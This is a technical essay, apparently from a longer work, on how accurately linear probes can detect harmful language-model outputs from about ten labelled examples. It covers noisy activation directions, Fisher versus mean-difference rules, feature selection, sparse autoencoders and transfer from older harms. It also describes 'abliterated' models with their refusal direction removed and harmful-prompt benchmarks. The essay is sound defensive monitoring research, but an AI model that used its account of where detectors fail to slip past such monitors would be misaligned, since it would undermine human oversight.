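In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction carries most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured its share in ten models. The share was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, about 97% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and 70% in Gemma-2-9B, the lowest of the ten. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few activations at a few token positions. Earlier work linked these values to attention sinks, which are tokens that a model attends to almost regardless of the text.

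The result can depend heavily on which tokens the developer includes. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the top direction's share dropped from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

This may explain an apparent conflict with *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which counted how many principal directions were needed to capture between 50% and 95% of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few were enough in the middle layers, and the number grew again just before the output. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the number declined gradually. Li and Subramani recorded activations at chosen words inside sentences, which would leave out most of Llama's outliers. The largest activations they found in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

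In the middle layer that Wang measured, rescaling each token's activations to the same overall size lowered the top direction's share from 99.5% to 5.8% and raised the entropy effective rank from 1.06 to 309. The rescaling made almost no difference at the last layer, where the top share was only 13%.

None of these studies measured D for a harm detector. They used ordinary text, and most treated each token as a separate data point, whereas a probe's input is often an average over a response. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined 18 models and found that the number of directions involved in predicting the next token depended on how varied the prompts were. A developer therefore has to measure the spectrum on the negatives the detector will process in use, after the same averaging over tokens.

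Guda's results also give some reason to doubt that the useful signal lies in the noisiest directions. In all 18 models, the direction that represents the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the noisiest directions. This finding concerns next-token prediction, though, and the direction that represents a kind of harmful content might be different.

### When one noisy direction spoils the average

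Return to the example with one direction of variance 100. If the harm shows up elsewhere, D is about 14,000 instead of 4,096, even though the activations are more concentrated than before. At Δ = 4, the predicted error with 20 labels rises from 39% to 44%. With 200 labels it rises from 21% to 32%, and with 2,000 from 5% to 11%. (The formula is a little pessimistic here, because it treats noise dominated by one direction as Gaussian. The true average error with 20 labels is a point or two lower.)

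The ten positives and ten negatives have different averages in the noisy direction by chance, and the classifier treats this difference as signal. New outputs vary so much in that direction that their position along it outweighs the rest of the score.

Such a direction holds 2.4% of the total variance, less than the 3% that Delisle and Tan found in Llama-3.1-8B when they excluded the first token. The top direction holds 97% when the first token is included. If the remaining variance were spread evenly across the other directions and the harm lay outside the top direction, D would exceed ten billion, and no realistic number of labels would help.

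The developer can find noisy directions without any positives. With 5,000 negatives, the estimated top direction in the example would be within about 5° of the true one, compared with about 56° if the developer had only 20 examples. Subtracting each output's component along the estimated direction brings D back to about 4,100. This changes only the probe's copy of the activations, not the language model. Delisle and Tan also remove the top direction when they train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as many features, only a few of them active at once. They subtract the direction from the input and add it back to the output. *Distance-based classifier by data transformation for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models* (2017) uses a similar transformation on gene-expression data before comparing distances to the class means.

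Removing the noisy direction is a mistake if harmful outputs differ from harmless ones along it. The developer can check this with few examples, because ten positives are enough to estimate their average along a single direction to within about a third of a standard deviation. If the positives clearly differ from the negatives there, the developer can keep that direction as a separate feature.

### Mean difference or covariance weighting

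Fisher's rule extends this idea to all directions at once by dividing each one by its noise variance. Even an accurate covariance does not make it the better choice. Bickel and Levina traced the rule's failure to a badly estimated covariance, but Minsker and colleagues analysed it with the exact covariance and found that when d is at least n, its error depends on d/n instead of r/n.

In one example, 50 directions have a variance of 1, another 4,046 have a variance of 0.01, and the class means are 4 apart along one of the first 50. The effective dimension D is about 50, so with 20 labels the mean-difference classifier has an error of 6%. Fisher's rule rescales every direction to the same variance, which magnifies the estimation errors in the 4,046 low-variance directions. This raises the effective dimension to 4,096 and the error to 39%, even though the developer has the covariance exactly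 right.

If the same separation lies along one of the quiet directions instead, D is about 504,000 and the mean-difference classifier has an error of 49%, while Fisher's rule stays at 39%. So the covariance alone is not enough to tell which rule is better.

The calculation depends on where the developer expects the signal to be. Let λᵢ be the noise variance along principal direction i, sᵢ the expected squared half-distance between the means along it, and aᵢ the weight the rule gives it. With few labels, the score has a signal of Σaᵢsᵢ and a noise variance of about Σaᵢ²λᵢ²/n, where Σ is a sum over directions. The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when aᵢ is proportional to sᵢ/λᵢ².

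Equal weights, as in the mean-difference classifier, are therefore right if the squared signal in each direction is proportional to the square of the noise variance λᵢ. Fisher's weights of 1/λᵢ are right if the squared signal is proportional to λᵢ itself. If the signal is equally likely to be in any direction, the weights should be 1/λᵢ², which gives noisy directions even less weight than Fisher's rule does. Equal weights are optimal in the worst case because the hard problems in the proof by Minsker and colleagues have a squared signal proportional to λᵢ², but a real harm need not follow that pattern.

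But when there are enough labels that d is far below n, Minsker and colleagues find that Fisher's rule does at least as well as the mean-difference classifier for any pair of means that can be told apart reliably. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) meets this condition because it fits Fisher's rule to between 643,000 and 1.22 million examples. It also tests shrinkage, which moves the estimated covariance towards one with no correlations between features. At full shrinkage, the rule is the naive Bayes classifier that Bickel and Levina recommended.

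Between the two rules lies a continuous family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use weights proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant added to every noise variance. A very large λ gives the mean-difference classifier, and a smaller one gives more influence to the covariance. They express λ in multiples of the average noise variance per activation, which was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so a fixed λ would mean entirely different rules in the two.

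Sadeghi and Becker estimated the covariance from fewer examples than there were activations. In that case, as λ goes to zero, the rule keeps the part of the mean difference that lies outside the directions in which the training examples vary, so it does not approach Fisher's rule. The pseudoinverse in Bickel and Levina's theorem keeps only the part inside those directions. With ten examples per class and equal noise in 4,096 directions, the part outside is more than 99% as long as the full mean difference, so a small λ avoids the failure their theorem describes.

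It can also protect against noisy directions that nobody has identified. Minsker and colleagues studied a close relative, the least-squares rule that fits every training label exactly. They proved that it reaches the minimax rate if there are at most about n/2 unusually noisy directions and little of the signal lies in them. In a simulation with 500 features and 30 labels, they raised the variance of the training noise to 1,000 times its normal value in 15 directions. The least-squares rule still classified well, but the mean-difference classifier failed.

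Experiments on language models give mixed results. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in each case the best direction for detection took more account of the covariance than the best direction for steering (adding the direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour). But their sentiment data alone contained 1,000 positive reviews, far more than the few labelled examples considered here. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared a mean-difference probe with a regularised logistic probe trained on textbook-style medical answers. The two lost about the same performance on average when the style changed, but on the most different style the mean-difference probe was ahead by 0.070 AUROC. The paper attributes this lead to the logistic probe having adapted too closely to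 the textbook style, which is plausible but untested.

There is less evidence for detectors built from only a handful of positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested a rule that compares an output's cosine similarity to the average positive with its similarity to the average negative, and does not use covariance. They left mean-difference and Fisher probes to future work.

A developer can still compare the options by calculation. Putting a weight aᵢ on a direction is equivalent to multiplying the activations along it by √aᵢ and then using the mean-difference classifier. The error formula therefore applies to each option, with Δ and D recalculated after the rescaling. Because the formula's inputs are noisy estimates, comparing two or three options chosen beforehand is safer than searching through hundreds for the lowest predicted error.

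### The calculation for ten positives

When there are many dimensions and few positives, the distance between the two sample averages greatly overestimates Δ, the distance between the true means. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, Δ is 4, and there are ten positives and thousands of negatives. The squared distance between the averages is then about 16 + 4,096/10 = 426, which gives an estimate for Δ of about 21. The estimate would be about 20 even if the classes had identical means.

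The excess comes from taking each example's dot product with itself. *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010) removes it by using only products of different examples. The estimate is the average dot product between two different positives, plus the average between two different negatives, minus twice the average between a positive and a negative. On average, it equals the true squared distance, whatever the covariance of each class. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark for differences spread over many features.

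With thousands of negatives, the whole calculation takes five steps.

1. Compute the activations exactly as the probe will use them, with the same layer and the same averaging over tokens. Subtract the average negative from every example.
2. Find the principal directions of the negatives, and remove or down-weight any whose variance is far above the rest. Use the adjusted activations from here on.
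3. Estimate Tr(Σ²) by taking many pairs of different negatives, squaring the dot product of each pair and averaging the squares.
4. Average the dot products of the 45 pairs of different positives. Call the result T. It estimates the squared distance between the means.
5. For each of the same 45 pairs, multiply the two positives' dot products with a negative, and average over pairs and negatives. Call the result V. The noise variance along the line joining the means is then σ² = V/T.

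From these, Δ² = T²/V and D = Tr(Σ²)·T²/V². Step 3 avoids squaring the estimated covariance matrix and summing its diagonal, which would overstate Tr(Σ²). With 5,000 negatives and equal noise in every direction, that method would give about 7,450 instead of 4,096.

Because the average of thousands of negatives is almost exact, ten positives are worth about 40 balanced labels, provided that the developer corrects the threshold for the unequal class sizes. The predicted error is

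Q(T / (2√(V + Tr(Σ²)/10))).

With equal noise and Δ = 4 this is 35%, slightly better than the 39% for 20 balanced labels.

T, the estimate of the squared distance, is the weak point of this calculation. By Chen and Qin's formulas, its variance with ten positives and many negatives is about Tr(Σ²)/45 + 0.4V. When D is 4,096 and the true squared distance is 16, the standard deviation is 9.9. Estimates within two standard deviations of the true value range from below zero to 36, so the estimated Δ could be anything from 0 to 6 and the predicted error anything from 50% to 20%. Chen and Qin designed their estimate for testing whether two means differ at all, and even that test, at the 5% level, would detect this difference only about half the time.

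If D is 50, the standard deviation is 2.7. The same range then puts Δ between 3.2 and 4.6, and the predicted error between 2% and 9%. So the prediction is most reliable when the detector is likely to work. When D is large, a developer with ten positives cannot expect to learn the direction or how far apart the classes are. Chen and Qin's normal approximation also assumes that no small set of directions dominates the noise, which is another reason to deal with noisy directions first. Even then, the approximation is rough with only ten positives.

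When Δ is this uncertain, it can be more useful to choose an acceptable error and solve the formula for D. For an error of at most 10% with ten positives and thousands of negatives, D has to be below about 33 if Δ is 3, 230 if Δ is 4 and 700 if Δ is 5. Unless Δ is greater than 5, a developer who starts with 4,096 equally noisy activations has to rule out more than four fifths of the directions before looking at the labels.

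## Assuming sparsity: selecting a few features

Sparsity is the assumption that the class means differ in only k of the d features, where k is much smaller than d. These k features are the useful ones. The developer does not know which they are, so must use the same few labels both to identify them and to set their weights. The number of labels this takes depends mostly on k and only weakly on d.

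### Noise accumulation

With 20 balanced labels, a separation of 4 and the whole difference in ten features, a mean-difference classifier that used only those ten would have an error of about 3%. With 90 useless features added, the error would be 9%. With 1,000 features in total it would be 29%, and with all 4,096 it would be 39%. A useless feature doesn't reduce the signal, but its average differs slightly between the two samples by chance, so the classifier gives it a small weight. Thousands of these weights together add more noise to the score than the ten useful features add signal.

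Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, call this noise accumulation. They studied naive Bayes, the rule that Bickel and Levina had recommended when the features come in a known order of importance. Fan and Fan dropped the known order. For balanced classes and uncorrelated features, their formula for the worst-case error becomes approximately

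Q(Δ²√(n/d) / 4).

If Δ grows more slowly than the fourth root of d/n, this error goes to one half, even as the Bayes error, Q(Δ/2), can go to zero. So the classes can become perfectly separable while the classifier does no better than chance. For example, with a hundred million features per label and a separation of 10, the formula gives an error of 49.9%, although the best rule would almost never err.

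Reducing the dimension at random does not help. Fan and Fan also proved that if a developer projects the data onto a random direction, the error tends to one half for almost every direction. In their simulation, 100 random directions gave an average error of 49.9%.

### Ranking the features and keeping the best

Their remedy is to discard most features before training. It takes four steps.

1. For each feature, subtract the average of the negatives from the average of the positives, and divide by the standard error of that difference, √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋). Here s² is the variance within a class and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. The result is the feature's t-statistic.
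2. Sort the features by the absolute size of their t-statistics.
3. Keep the top m features.
4. Train naive Bayes on those m features alone.

A developer can also choose m from the data. With balanced classes, let S be the sum of the squared t-statistics of the top m features, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. Fan and Fan choose the m that maximises S²/(λ(m + S)). This is the error formula for the mean-difference classifier with m in place of D and an estimate in place of Δ, apart from λ, which penalises features that duplicate each other's noise. The best m can be smaller than k, even when the developer knows exactly which features are useful, because the faintest ones add more noise than signal.

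In the main simulation, about 90 of 4,500 features differed between the classes, only a few of them by more than one standard deviation. Each class had 30 training examples. Naive Bayes on all the features had an error of 25.2%. Selecting an average of about 30 features reduced the error to 1.5%. If the developer had known the features' true order of importance, the lowest possible error with this method would have been 0.2%, so having to find the features from the labels added only 1.3 percentage points.

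The results on real gene-expression data were less uniform. On lung cancer data with 12,533 genes and 16 training samples of each of two cancers, the method kept 31 genes and misclassified 7 of 149 test samples. On prostate data with 102 training samples, it kept two genes and misclassified 9 of 34 test samples. Those test samples came from a different experiment, which may explain part of the error.

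With only ten positives, a developer should change the first step by estimating each feature's variance from the thousands of negatives and using it for both classes. This estimate is accurate, and the two-Gaussian model assumes both classes have the same noise. If the developer instead estimates the positives' variance separately, the standard error depends almost entirely on that variance, which ten examples estimate poorly. About 13 of 4,086 useless features would then have a t-statistic beyond ±4 by chance, compared with about 0.3 if the noise variance were known.

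### The limit that remains under sparsity

Selection fails when the useful features are too few and too weak to stand out. Donoho and Jin (2008), in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*, describe this situation with the rare/weak model, in which k of the d features are useful and each differs between the classes by the same small amount. The strength τ is a useful feature's average z-score in the training set, where the z-score is the difference between the classes divided by its standard error. Values of τ from 2 to 4 count as weak. If τ is 3 and k is 10, about five useful features will have a z-score above 3 in absolute value, but so will about 11 of the 4,086 useless ones.

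Donoho and Jin let d go to infinity and write k as d^(1−β) and τ as √(2r ln d), so a higher β means useful features are rarer and a higher r means they are stronger. The error of classification with a well-chosen threshold goes to zero above a boundary in the (β, r) plane and to 50% below it. The boundary is r = β − ½ when β is between ½ and ¾, and r = (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is higher.

Their result concerns classifiers that select features with a threshold. Jin (2009) proved in *Impossibility of successful classification when useful features are rare and weak* that below the boundary no classifier of any kind beats chance. Ingster, Pouet and Tsybakov (2009) proved a minimax version in *Sparse classification boundaries* that also covers a fixed number of positives, even one. They found that selection matters less once k exceeds roughly √d (64 for 4,096 features). Adding up all the features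 then reaches the boundary if all the differences have the same sign, as they assume.

These limits assume that the number of labels hardly grows while the total separation between the classes grows without bound. A developer is more likely to face a fixed separation and to wonder how many labels to collect. Azar and Nadler (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification*, adapted Jin's proof to that case. In the notation used here, their boundary lies near

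n = 8k·ln(d/k) / Δ².

The formula comes from comparing the z-scores of the useful features with the largest z-scores among the useless ones. If the classes are balanced and the useful features are equally strong, each useful feature has an average z-score of √(nΔ²/4k). Roughly d·exp(−t²/2) useless features have a z-score beyond ±t, and this number falls to k when t is √(2 ln(d/k)). If the useful features reach that z-score, most of the features above a suitable threshold are useful. Setting √(nΔ²/4k) equal to √(2 ln(d/k)) and solving for n gives the boundary.

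For 4,096 features and a separation of 4, this threshold is about 30 labels when k is 10 and about 186 when k is 100. The mean-difference classifier without selection needs about 710 labels to reach an error of 10%. That figure is not directly comparable with the thresholds, which describe the limit as d goes to infinity. In that limit, every classifier's error tends to one half if there are fewer labels than the threshold, and can approach the Bayes error if there are more. The thresholds do not determine the error of a real detector.

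For a fixed d, the error changes gradually. The table below gives approximate errors for 4,096 features and a separation of 4, assuming that the noise is known, the useful features are equally strong, and the developer happens to choose the best threshold.

| Balanced labels | No selection | Selection, 10 useful features | Selection, 100 useful features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 23% | 39% |
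| 30 | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| 40 | 35% | 7% | 35% |
| 186 | 22% | 2% | 12% |
| 710 | 10% | 2% | 3% |

At the boundary, the error is about 12% in both cases. The row for 40 labels applies to the running example, because ten positives and thousands of negatives are equivalent to about 40 balanced labels. Selection turns a useless detector into a fairly good one if the harm shows up in ten features, but brings no improvement if it shows up in 100. In that case, the best threshold keeps nearly every feature.

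Donoho and Jin's boundary would suggest that fewer labels are needed. For k = 10, it lies at a z-score of about 1.9, which a separation of 4 reaches with only nine labels, but the error there is still about 40%. In their limit, a classifier can succeed even when most of the features it selects are useless, because the total separation of the useful ones keeps growing. Here Δ is fixed at 4, so Azar and Nadler's formula is the better guide.

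Classifying well is easier than finding every useful feature. Azar and Nadler show that reliably finding them all requires about 8k·ln(d − k + 1)/Δ² labels, which is 42 for ten features and 415 for 100. Even if a detector works, its selected features may therefore not fully account for what distinguishes the harm. Azar and Nadler also prove that unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed under sparsity.

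### Higher-criticism thresholding

The best threshold in the table depends on k and on the strength of the useful features, neither of which the developer knows. Donoho and Jin set the threshold with a method called higher criticism. It uses each feature's p-value, which is the probability that a useless feature would have a z-score at least as far from zero.

If every feature were useless, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the i-th smallest of d would be close to i/d. Useful features add extra small values. Higher criticism looks for the point where the surplus is greatest compared with what chance would produce:

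1. Compute a z-score and a p-value for each feature, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. For each i up to a tenth of d, compute √d·(i/d − πᵢ) / √((i/d)(1 − i/d)), where πᵢ is the i-th smallest p-value.
3. Find the i for which this is highest, and keep the i features with the smallest p-values.

Suppose that the 20th smallest of 4,096 p-values is 0.001. By chance alone, it would be near 0.0049, and only about four p-values would be as small as 0.001. The formula in the second step puts the surplus at 3.6 standard deviations. If no other i gives a higher score, the developer keeps 20 features and should expect about four of them to be useless.

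Many statisticians would instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are useless. Donoho and Jin show that this fails in part of the region where classification is possible. When the useful features are very weak, a good classifier has to accept many useless ones to include enough useful ones, and a strict limit on false discoveries prevents this. An idealised version of higher criticism, which uses expected instead of observed p-values, succeeds wherever the best possible threshold does. For the few-label case, where the number of labels stays bounded as d grows, they also announce that choosing the threshold by cross-validation fails in this model, while higher criticism still succeeds.

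The method needs p-values that behave as the theory assumes, but Donoho and Jin ignore correlations between features, and activations are correlated. A noisy direction that runs through hundreds of activations can shift them all together when the ten positives happen to lie on one side of it. Higher criticism would then wrongly indicate hundreds of useful features. The developer can check for this by treating ten randomly drawn negatives as positives, rerunning the method, and repeating this many times with new draws. If these fake positives often produce as large a surplus of small p-values as the real ones, the surplus is not evidence of useful features.

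*Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (Moryoussef and Kipnis, November 2026) extends higher criticism to many classes, which could matter to a developer who wants to tell several kinds of harm apart. The method tests whether each feature's average differs among the classes, since a feature may help overall without clearly separating any two. If the number of classes stays fixed as d grows, the boundary is the same as for two classes. If the number grows in proportion to the logarithm of d, the useful features must be stronger, and below the new boundary no classifier does better than chance.

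Moryoussef and Kipnis also tested the method on five biological datasets. One had 130 samples of mouse heart tissue, with 46,120 measurements per sample, and the task was to classify the samples by eight times of day. Selection kept about 460 of the measurements and raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 32% to 76%. For each dataset, Moryoussef and Kipnis reported whichever of two tests gave the higher accuracy, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

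### Whether activations are sparse in a known basis

All these methods need the difference to be sparse in the developer's features. If a separation of 4 is spread evenly over ten activations, each differs by about 1.3 standard deviations. A random rotation of the 4,096 axes keeps the same separation but spreads it over all the features, at about 0.06 standard deviations each, which makes selection useless. So the developer needs a basis (a choice of axes) in which the difference is sparse, and has to choose it before seeing the labels.

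The raw activations passed from layer to layer are a doubtful choice, because nothing obvious in the model's design ties a concept to a single one of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem more promising, because they rewrite activations as a much larger number of features that often have a recognisable meaning. The larger number costs little. With ten useful features and a separation of 4, Azar and Nadler's boundary rises from 30 labels for 4,096 features to about 47 for 131,000 and 58 for a million. If a harm involves 100 raw activations but only ten SAE features, the SAE would reduce the requirement from 186 labels to around 50. (These figures are rough, since SAE features are zero most of the time and their noise is far from Gaussian.)

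Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in practice in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes on the last token's activations in Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they ranked the SAE features by how much each feature's average differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression that favours few nonzero weights. This is close to Fan and Fan's procedure. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw activations.

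They measured what SAE probes add to the methods a developer already has. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and, separately, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average test AUROC at any setting. Validation scores are unreliable when data is mislabelled, so for that case they flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again showed no advantage.

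Results varied across tasks, which the averages don't show. In each of the first two experiments, the SAE probes scored best on validation data for up to 40 of the tasks. But with only a few labels, the choice between methods is unreliable, and an added method can score best by luck. A developer with ten positive examples therefore cannot be confident of noticing when an SAE would help.

Two other findings may help explain why SAEs did not help. Probes with more SAE features did better, which suggests that many of the tasks are not very sparse in this basis. Some features were narrower than the concept they seemed to represent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99 but did not respond to the French translation, and its AUROC on translated sentences was 0.64.

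These results don't rule out that harms are sparse. The 113 tasks were mostly ordinary text classification, and a better SAE might separate concepts more cleanly. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that SAE-based probes had an advantage over probes on raw activations in monitoring tasks. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of the model's true features might help only a little, because probes on raw activations may already leave little room for improvement.

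### What single-purpose neurons would imply

Two publications from late 2026 have revived an older candidate for the basis, the individual neurons inside a model's layers. Many researchers had given up on neurons because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable, and estimates that roughly 90% of those in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

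This would help a few-label detector in one respect: the developer would have a meaningful basis without training an SAE, because neurons are a fixed part of the model. Treating positive and negative activations as separate features doubles d, but with ten useful features and a separation of 4, this adds only about three or four labels to the boundary.

Clean neurons would also be easier to describe, and a developer could use the descriptions to exclude irrelevant neurons before looking at any labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with SAE features, asking a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task and keeping only the top one. On inputs that differed from the training data, this raised the AUROC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. These gains were small compared with what the probes had lost because of the change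 in inputs.

A harm is sparse only if few neurons differ in activity between harmful and harmless outputs. Finding that each neuron responds to one concept does not establish this, because many neurons may respond to the same concept. Five hundred neurons could each respond to some aspect of fraud, for example. The harm may also combine many concepts. Ten fraudulent messages might involve banks, urgency, false identities and requests for passwords, with different neurons active in each message. SAEs have the same problem. They ensure that few features are active on any one input, but many features may still differ between one class of inputs and another.

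A developer can get some evidence on this from an older harm with hundreds of labelled examples. They can rank the features on one half of that data, then measure the error on the other half for increasing values of m. This shows roughly how many features the older harm needs. If about ten are enough, selection is worth trying on the new harm with ten positives. If the number is nearer 30, selection is much less promising, because at a separation of 4 even the best threshold would leave an error of about 26%.

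## Borrowing a direction from the language model or from related harms

Sparsity reduces the number of features that matter, but the developer still has to find them with the new labels. The search is easier if another source indicates how the class means differ. A language model's activations already separate many kinds of text, and older harms may have hundreds of labelled examples. A developer may be able to use either source to find a low-dimensional subspace that contains the difference between the class means, or to roughly estimate the direction of that difference.

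### A known subspace

A subspace of r dimensions consists of every weighted sum of r fixed directions. If the developer knows one that contains the line joining the means, they can reduce each output's 4,096 activations to r coordinates and train a mean-difference classifier on those. The separation stays the same, and the noise in all the other directions drops out of the score. With equal noise in every direction, r replaces d in the error formula:

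error ≈ Q((Δ/2) / √(1 + 4r/(nΔ²))).

A borrowed subspace will usually be at an angle to the line. If c is the cosine of that angle, the separation inside the subspace is cΔ, which replaces Δ in the formula. The table gives errors for the running example at a separation of 4, where ten positives and thousands of negatives are equivalent to about 40 balanced labels.

| Dimension of the subspace | c = 1 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.5 |
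|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| 100 | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| 500 | 16% | 25% | 39% |
| Any, with unlimited labels | 2% | 5% | 16% |

Using all 4,096 activations gives an error of 35%. A known subspace of 100 dimensions lowers this to 6%, but knowing only that 100 features matter, without knowing which, leaves it at 35%. A poor subspace can be worse than using every activation. One with 500 dimensions and a cosine of 0.5 gives an error of 39%.

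### A rough direction

A subspace of one dimension is a single direction, and the developer then has nothing left to set except the threshold. Let u be a borrowed direction of length 1, and let c be the cosine of its angle with the line joining the means. The detector scores an output x by the dot product x·u. Along u, the means are c times as far apart as they are along the true line, while equal noise has the same standard deviation in both directions. The separation is therefore cΔ, and with balanced classes and the best threshold the error is

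Q(cΔ/2).

For c = 0.5 (an angle of 60°) and Δ = 4, this is Q(1), or 16%. The developer needs no positives to build this detector and can set the threshold using the negatives alone. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch 37% of positives.

Ten positives used alone do much worse than a borrowed direction. In 4,096 equally noisy directions, their mean difference has a cosine of only about 0.19 with the true line, and reaching 0.5 would take about 85 positives. Combining the ten positives with a borrowed direction in the best proportion lowers the error only from 16% to 15%. With 100 positives, it would fall to 10%.

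One source for u is an older harm. With 1,000 positives, thousands of negatives and a separation of 4, the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.89 with the older harm's true direction. If the true directions of the two harms have a cosine of 0.6, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.53 with the new harm's true direction.

Both assumptions limit the possible directions to a share of the sphere that vanishes as the dimension d grows, which Rohban and colleagues say is necessary for beating chance. A lower-dimensional subspace takes up a share of exactly zero. The directions within a fixed angle of u, if that angle is below 90°, take up a share that shrinks roughly like (1 − c²)^(d/2), where c is the cosine of the angle.

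That alone does not make a detector useful. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one in ten billion uniformly random directions have a cosine of at least 0.1 with u, but a detector using such a direction can still have an error of 42% at Δ = 4. A subspace helps only if r is small compared with the number of labels, and a rough direction helps only if c is large enough.

When the noise differs between directions, the cosine alone is not enough to predict the error. The error also depends on the noise along u, because the separation along u is the distance between the means along u divided by the standard deviation of the noise along u. A borrowed direction can therefore have a lower error than Q(cΔ/2) if the noise along it is low, and a higher error if the noise is high.

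### Learning the subspace from earlier tasks

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out how much a learner can gain from earlier tasks. They assumed T earlier tasks with n₁ labelled examples each and a new task with n₂ examples. Every task has a numerical label that is a weighted sum of the same r hidden features, plus noise. Each hidden feature is a weighted sum of the d inputs. Their method fits the hidden features to all the earlier tasks together, then freezes them and uses the new examples to fit only the r weights.

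Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that the extra squared error on the new task is at most about

dr/(n₁T) + r/n₂.

Training from scratch would give an error of about d/n₂. With the earlier examples, the number of new labels needed grows with r instead of d, and each earlier example helps reduce the first term.

The theorem requires the earlier tasks to have inputs that vary in every direction that the new task's inputs do, and weights that are spread fairly evenly over all r hidden features. It also requires at least 2r earlier tasks, each with many more examples than input dimensions. For ten hidden features and 4,096 activations, a developer would need at least 20 older harms with well over 4,096 labels each, which is probably more than most developers have.

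*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* by Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) gives a method that works with only a few examples per task if there are enough tasks. Their guarantee assumes Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. When the earlier tasks are diverse, the method needs on the order of dr² examples in total, or about 410,000 here. They also proved that no method can find the subspace accurately unless the total is well above dr, which is about 41,000.

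They split the error on the new task into two parts, δ² + r/n₂, where δ is the sine of the largest angle between the estimated subspace and the true one. New labels reduce only the second part. If δ² is much larger than d/n₂, the developer would do better to ignore the earlier tasks, a problem known as negative transfer. This mostly happens after labels accumulate, because d/n₂ is large when there are few. In the table above, a subspace with a cosine of 0.5 can never bring the error below 16%, while a classifier trained on all 4,096 activations reaches 16% with about 85 positives.

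The coverage requirement is necessary. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that if none of the earlier tasks depends on a hidden feature, the data from those tasks contains no information about that feature, so no method can recover it.

Instead of discarding some directions completely, a developer can keep all d inputs and give more weight to those that were useful in earlier tasks. Du and colleagues also analysed this method. It improves on starting from scratch when the number of directions containing most of the earlier solutions is small compared with Tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖, the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest variance in any direction.

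Both papers prove results about predicting numbers with squared error, so they do not give a detector's error rate. A developer also cannot apply them by treating the language model's training as the earlier tasks and its activations as the hidden features. In that case r would be 4,096, the number of activations, and the theorems would give no guarantee for ten positives. To benefit, the developer has to find a much smaller set of directions within the activations.

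### Harmful intent in twelve models

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a single direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The study used 12 small models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and 896 to 2,048 activations per layer. The three models from each family were a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version whose makers had removed the direction that leads it to refuse requests.

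For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted the direction to 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from another, Alpaca. A further 50 of each served to choose the layer. The test set contained 370 more AdvBench requests and 500 more Alpaca instructions, along with prompts from three collections that had played no part in fitting:

- HarmBench, with 200 harmful requests
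- JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests
- XSTest, with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The best method started from the mean difference and adjusted it to raise a smoothed version of the AUROC on the training examples. Averaged over the 12 models, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 and a true-positive rate of 0.797 at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.975 and 0.706 for the plain mean-difference classifier. Removing a model's ability to refuse (abliteration) changed its AUROC by at most 0.003.

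The direction also worked on the unfamiliar collections. Its average AUROC against Alpaca instructions was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench, compared with 0.992 for AdvBench. More than half of the harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, so the true-positive rate on unfamiliar sources alone is probably below 0.797.

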